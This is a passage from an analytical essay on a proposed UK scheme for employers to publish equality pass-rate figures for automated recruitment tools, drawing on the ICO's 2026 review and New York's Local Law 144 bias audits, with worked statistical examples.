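He also started with more information than a rejected applicant would have. He knew that software had checked his face and that the stated reason was a mismatch, and he could cite published research showing that some facial recognition systems work less well on darker skin. An applicant rejected by a CV screen may not know that software was involved.

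This is a strong reason to look beyond individual claims, as the 2021 article does. In a later paper, Kelly-Lyth cites pages 918 to 923 of the article for the view that enforcement by public bodies is crucial. The ICO and the EHRC do not have to wait for a victim to suspect something, and both can demand information about all of an employer's applicants. But the EHRC can open a formal investigation into a particular employer only if it suspects an unlawful act, so it too needs some initial evidence.

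## Would publishing equality figures work, and how has the proposal fared?

A rejected applicant needs figures that compare groups, and the employer may already hold them. Kelly-Lyth proposes a transparent recruitment scheme that would encourage, but not require, employers to publish these figures from their data protection impact assessments. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission would run the scheme together.

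The two regulators have complementary strengths. The ICO can require an employer to show it a DPIA and knows what one should contain, but discrimination is not its main field. The EHRC knows which gaps between groups matter in equality law, but it does not routinely see DPIAs.

Giving employers a strong enough incentive to publish is harder. An employer that publishes a bad figure gives claimants evidence against it, while a rival that publishes nothing risks very little. Employers therefore need to gain something from publishing, such as a better reputation among applicants.

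British experience with pay gap reporting suggests that reputation matters. Since 2017, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. Jack Blundell's *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (2021) compared employers on either side of that threshold and found that reporting narrowed the gap by 1.6 percentage points, mostly through lower pay for men. Many women in his survey would accept a lower salary to avoid an employer with a large gap. But voluntary reporting has a worse record, which is a bad sign for a scheme that relies on employers to come forward. Think, Act, Report, the voluntary government scheme that preceded the compulsory duty, had signed up nearly 300 companies by 2015, of which only a handful had published their pay gaps.

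### What people could do with published pass rates

If the employer in the graduate scheme example published its pass rates of 20% for men and 12% for women, a rejected woman could show that the tool disadvantaged women without having to get data from the employer. She would still have to show that the tool disadvantaged her personally, and the employer could still try to justify it. She also has only months to bring a claim, so an annual figure might come out too late. The previous year's figure would help if the employer had not changed the tool.

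A union could compare employers that use the same product. If women pass at 60% of the men's rate at one firm and 95% at another, the first firm may have set the tool up badly, and the union could press it to explain. A large published gap could also give the EHRC grounds to suspect an unlawful act, which it needs before it can formally investigate an employer. The ICO could ask the same employer how it had assessed the risk in its DPIA and what it did in response.

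All of this depends on what exactly employers publish. Suppose a company uses one tool to fill engineering and marketing jobs, with these results:

| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Marketing | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 1.13 |

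Women do worse than men in both competitions, but the company could truthfully publish a combined figure in which women do better, because most of them applied for the jobs with the higher pass rate. In her 2023 paper, Kelly-Lyth calls for legislation to set standards for published material so that individuals and unions can understand and compare it.

### Do employers have figures to publish?

The scheme assumes that DPIAs contain equality metrics. *Recruitment rewired*, a review the ICO published on 31 March 2026, is a useful test of this. According to its *Introduction*, ICO staff searched the web, including case studies on the sites of more than ten suppliers, for employers that seemed to be automating recruitment. They contacted 37, chosen to cover a range of sectors, suppliers and hiring stages, and held 16 video meetings and 21 discussions by correspondence. Employers also sent in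 documents, including DPIAs and privacy notices. The ICO describes this as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". Because it did not study what happened to applicants, the review shows what employers check but not how biased their tools are.

The DPIAs were often poor. According to the ICO's *DPIAs*, a chapter of the review, several employers had not realised that they needed one. Several existing DPIAs were badly out of date, and many employers had left the risk assessment blank or identified no risks. One employer let a psychometric test decide whom to interview. Its DPIA consisted largely of yes-or-no answers, and one member of the legal team had written, reviewed and approved it. Another employer used a chatbot for first interviews and rated the remaining risk as "very high", but did nothing to reduce it and did not consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing these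 documents might embarrass the employers, but it would not give applicants any figures.

Even a good DPIA may not contain pass rates. The ICO praises examples that identify risks clearly, explain the safeguards and include technical information from the supplier, but it does not mention comparisons between groups. Kelly-Lyth acknowledged in 2023 that the law sets no concrete standard or format for this part of a DPIA. An employer that assesses a tool before using it also has no results from its own applicants. The first version of its DPIA can only report trials or the supplier's tests, which may have involved very different people, so the scheme would have to require employers to update their figures.

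The review does not make clear how many employers test for bias. In its chapter on fairness, the ICO writes that "many employers" reported asking developers about bias testing, running trials or monitoring results, for example through monthly reviews. In its summary, it says that only "a few" regularly reviewed outcomes. Both statements could be true, since asking a supplier about its tests is much easier than checking one's own results. One employer used a tool that rated candidates green, amber or red, but did not track how often recruiters offered jobs to people rated red.

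More encouragingly, most of the tools ended with an optional question about demographic characteristics, and employers used the answers only to monitor bias. Many employers could therefore calculate pass rates even if they have not done so. A scheme would have to persuade them to calculate the rates as well as publish them.

Employers would be starting from a low level of openness. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that some privacy notices were not specific or visible enough to tell candidates about automated decisions, and some employers referred candidates to another company's privacy policy. At an ICO discussion held for the review, unions and civil society groups argued that employers should routinely monitor and report aggregated data instead of focusing on whether they had treated particular people fairly. This is close to Kelly-Lyth's reason for wanting equality metrics.

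### What happened in New York

New York City made publication compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by that of the most successful group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not itself forbid a tool that selects one group at half the rate of the most successful group.

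Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for this information as jobseekers might. The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18, about 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement and largely leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. If an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

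Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the American rule of thumb. Most tools may perform that well, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits cannot show which explanation is right, and a voluntary British scheme would have the same problem.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

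The audits that employers publish can also mislead. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 of them and identified missing demographic data as a major weakness. A British scheme could easily have the same problem, because an optional question at the end of an application misses everyone who gives up earlier or declines to answer. Suppose that in the graduate scheme example all the men stated their sex but 400 of the 1,000 women did not, and only 20 of those 400 passed. Of the 600 women who answered, 100 passed, or 16.7%. The published ratio would be 0.83, although the true ratio is 0.6.

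New York's measure can also hide a gap. For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 540 men and 460 women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But the top 200 would include about 117 men and 83 women, a ratio of roughly 0.7.

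These technical lessons apply to Britain, but the low publication rate is weaker evidence of how British employers would behave. New York employers were deciding whether a legal duty covered them, while British employers would be deciding whether to join a scheme. American employers also face large class actions, which may make them more reluctant to publish bad results than British employers, who mostly face individual claims. The New York audits cover only race and sex, whereas a British scheme would presumably also have to cover disability and age, for which comparable groups are harder to define.

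Data protection law might also make an employer's silence more revealing in Britain. Economists argue that if buyers know a seller has information about quality, they will treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers will disclose. Applicants could reason in the same way about an employer that must have a DPIA but publishes nothing from it. This works only if applicants know that the employer uses a hiring algorithm and has measured its effects, and the ICO's findings suggest that they often know neither. British employers also judge in their own favour which rules cover them. Most of those in the ICO's review thought they were probably not making solely automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were.

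### From an incentive to a duty

By 2023 Kelly-Lyth was arguing that employers should have to assess the effects of software that manages people at work. She made the proposal with Anna Thomas, a co-founder of the research body IFOW, in *Algorithmic management* (2023). As Kelly-Lyth summarises it in her other paper of that year, employers would consult the people affected and publish a redacted version of each assessment.

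Besides its legal force, this differs from the 2021 scheme in covering the management of existing staff as well as hiring, and in letting outsiders read the assessment itself and see how the employer had weighed the risks. Employers with bad results could not opt out. Redaction could protect personal data and trade secrets, but employers could also use it to remove awkward figures. Kelly-Lyth says that published assessments should contain what a claimant needs to identify discrimination and support a claim, so the comparisons between groups would have to be left unredacted.

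The ICO's review gives some reason to doubt that a legal requirement is enough. DPIAs are already compulsory, yet some employers skipped them or only half completed them. Publication would help, since anyone could notice a blank risk assessment, but a regulator would still have to act on it.

Kelly-Lyth does not present the new proposal as a retreat from the old one. In her paper on algorithmic discrimination, she cites the 2021 article in ten footnotes but never mentions the transparent recruitment scheme, even when she discusses how to get information to claimants. Perhaps she left it out because she was writing about EU law and legislation rather than about what two British regulators could do.

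Kelly-Lyth also contributed to a broader set of proposals, *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023). This "blueprint" combines impact assessments with bans on some kinds of data collection, a ban on fully automated dismissal, and rights to human review and consultation. Her 2021 scheme leaves the underlying rules on discrimination unchanged, so it relies much more heavily on information, which is only one of several protections in the blueprint.

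The UK does not appear to have adopted either the voluntary scheme or the compulsory assessments for private employers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not require employers to publish equality metrics. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but the standard does not cover private companies and is not a system for reporting pass rates. The UK government's guide to recruitment promotes testing and assessing AI tools as good practice.

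The ICO has moved slightly towards Kelly-Lyth's proposal. It now expects employers to provide information "on the accuracy and performance of the tools they are using", though this need not include results for each protected group. Its announcement of the review, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), also says that automated decisions must be transparent, fair and easy to understand. The ICO's *Next steps* reports that 16 employers have agreed to act on its recommendations and that the ICO has set them a deadline. The ICO is dealing with each employer privately, so applicants and unions still have no figures to compare.

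### How others have used the article

IFOW included the article in a collection of research, praising its "sophisticated analysis" and mentioning its policy proposals without describing them. This is weak evidence of outside influence. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who chose the article for the collection, later wrote several papers with Kelly-Lyth, and her other co-author, Thomas, helped to found IFOW.

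McCormack-George's 2021 summary is more independent and discusses the substance, but it concentrates on indirect discrimination and justification and does not test the scheme. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed two citations of the article in March 2025, but this count adds little because the index would miss many law journals and books.

Kelly-Lyth has made the most detailed use of the article. Her 2023 paper cites particular pages for the duty to reduce bias, the limits of individual data rights and the need for public enforcement. Discussion of the legal arguments has therefore continued longer than discussion of the transparent recruitment scheme. Hacker, Poe and Parviainen address some of the same questions, such as justification and proof, but do not critique the article's proposal. There seems to be no sustained published critique of the scheme.
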